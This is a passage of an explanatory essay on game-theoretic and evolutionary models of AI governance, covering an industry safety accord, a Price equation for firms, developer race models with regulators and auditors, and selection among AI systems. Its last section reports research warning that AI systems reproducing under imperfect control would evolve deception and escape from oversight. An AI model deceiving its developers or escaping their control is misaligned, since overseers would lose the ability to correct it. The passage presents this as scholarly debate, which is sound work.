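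Under the accord, each company promises to set up internal controls, work with an independent external auditor and have a committee of its board review the findings. The accord doesn't require companies to police one another. Trump called it "morally binding", and Gold and Talcott (2026) said in *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact* that it raised questions about enforcement.

### A Price equation for companies that use AI

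Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, instead treats people and AI systems as the units, and teams and companies as the groups they belong to. He distinguishes a group's performance (how well it does its job) from its fitness (how far its budget, staff and practices expand). A mediocre team can grow if it is good at winning budgets. The distinction is useful because it separates a company's goals from what its internal rules reward.

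Harré's version of the Price equation has a between-group part and separate within-group parts for people and for AI systems. It also has cross terms, which measure whether people's fitness varies with the performance of the AI systems they work with, and the reverse. These parts do not always add up to the total change in average performance. For example, many identical companies might each have one person, with a performance and fitness of 1, and one AI system, with 3 for both. The system leaves three copies for every successor of the person, so average performance rises from 2 to 2.5. But every covariance in the equation is zero, because the people are all alike, as are the AI systems and the companies. The equation therefore misses the replacement of people by AI, which it should surely capture. It does balance if each member is a person paired with an AI system and the two add their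 performance and their fitness.

Harré illustrates sanctions with a prisoner's dilemma in which defecting always saves a player one year in jail. Each defection adds a penalty equal to a severity factor times the number of the player's earlier defections. Defecting no longer benefits the player once this penalty exceeds one year. With a severity of 0.3, that happens after four defections.

The example assumes that every defection is detected. If only one in ten is, the expected penalty is a tenth as large, and a player needs 34 defections on record, or about 340 in total, before defecting is no longer worthwhile. Graduated sanctions punish early mistakes lightly, which suits minor faults but not cases where a single failure could be catastrophic.

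In his model, sets of rules spread among companies according to the performance they produce minus the cost of monitoring and enforcing them. He discusses trading firms, Amazon's shift scheduling, the body that manages internet domain names, and Maine's lobster fisheries. These cases show that groups use the kinds of rules he describes, but he doesn't estimate the terms of his equation for any of them. He lists how to measure the cross terms as an open question.

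### Race models with a regulator

Some other models leave out selection between groups. *To Regulate or Not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models developers who race for a large prize. A reckless developer moves s times as fast as a careful one but loses everything with probability p. The main results follow from comparing average winnings over the same period, with the prize set to 1.

1. Two careful developers win half the prize each.
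2. Two reckless developers win s(1 − p)/2 each.
3. If a reckless developer races against a careful one, it wins s(1 − p) and the careful one wins nothing.

Developers are better off if all are careful when p exceeds 1 − 1/s. But when careful and reckless developers are equally common, the careful ones do better only if p exceeds 1 − 1/(3s). If recklessness makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 33 and 78 per cent. Between these thresholds, recklessness tends to spread although it leaves all developers worse off, and a regulator can help. Below 33 per cent, the developers themselves do better by taking the risk, so in the model a penalty for speed can do harm. That conclusion leaves out harm to the public, which could justify a penalty at a much lower risk.

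In the model from *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han and colleagues, 2022), developers choose whether to promise to be careful, and only those who break the promise are punished. This avoided the harm from punishing all risk-taking. SB 53 is somewhat similar because it fines companies that violate their own frameworks, but it requires large developers to publish one. The White House accord has promises but no fines for breaking them.

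*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models private regulators that a government pays to check AI companies. In the model, regulators paid only for catching unsafe behaviour have little reason to invest in better methods, because companies adapt to how closely they are watched. It works better to pay regulators routinely and withhold the money when they miss something they should have found. States that rely on independent auditors could test this, for instance with the repeated audits described above.

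These models fit AI companies better than group selection does, because they need no separate groups. Their weakness is that nobody has good values for s or p. The chance of a disaster is especially hard to estimate from experience if the disaster has never happened.

### Selection on AI systems

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) apply evolutionary theory to AI with AI systems, not companies, as the members. They ask what happens if these systems vary, reproduce and pass on their traits. In their "breeder" scenario, people decide which systems reproduce. In their "ecosystem" scenario, systems copy themselves in an open environment, and cheating and deception evolve. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* reports their warning that any imperfect control over reproduction will favour systems that escape it, much as antibiotics favour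 resistant bacteria. This is the arms race between suppressors and their targets, but it can't be used to predict whether a fine will restrain a company.

The philosopher Maarten Boudry is less worried about selection under human control. In *The selfish machine?* (2024), he and Simon Friederich answered an earlier version of the argument by comparing AI development to animal domestication. Developers choose which systems to keep and can select for obedience, so even fierce competition between companies need not produce selfish AI. Boudry and Friederich agree that systems that reproduced without human supervision could be very dangerous.

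The two sides therefore disagree mainly about the breeder scenario. Müller and colleagues point out that farmers bred animals for traits that did not make them harder to control, whereas developers select for intelligence, which may help a system deceive its developers. To settle the disagreement, researchers would have to find out whether more capable systems become harder to control when developers also select for obedience.
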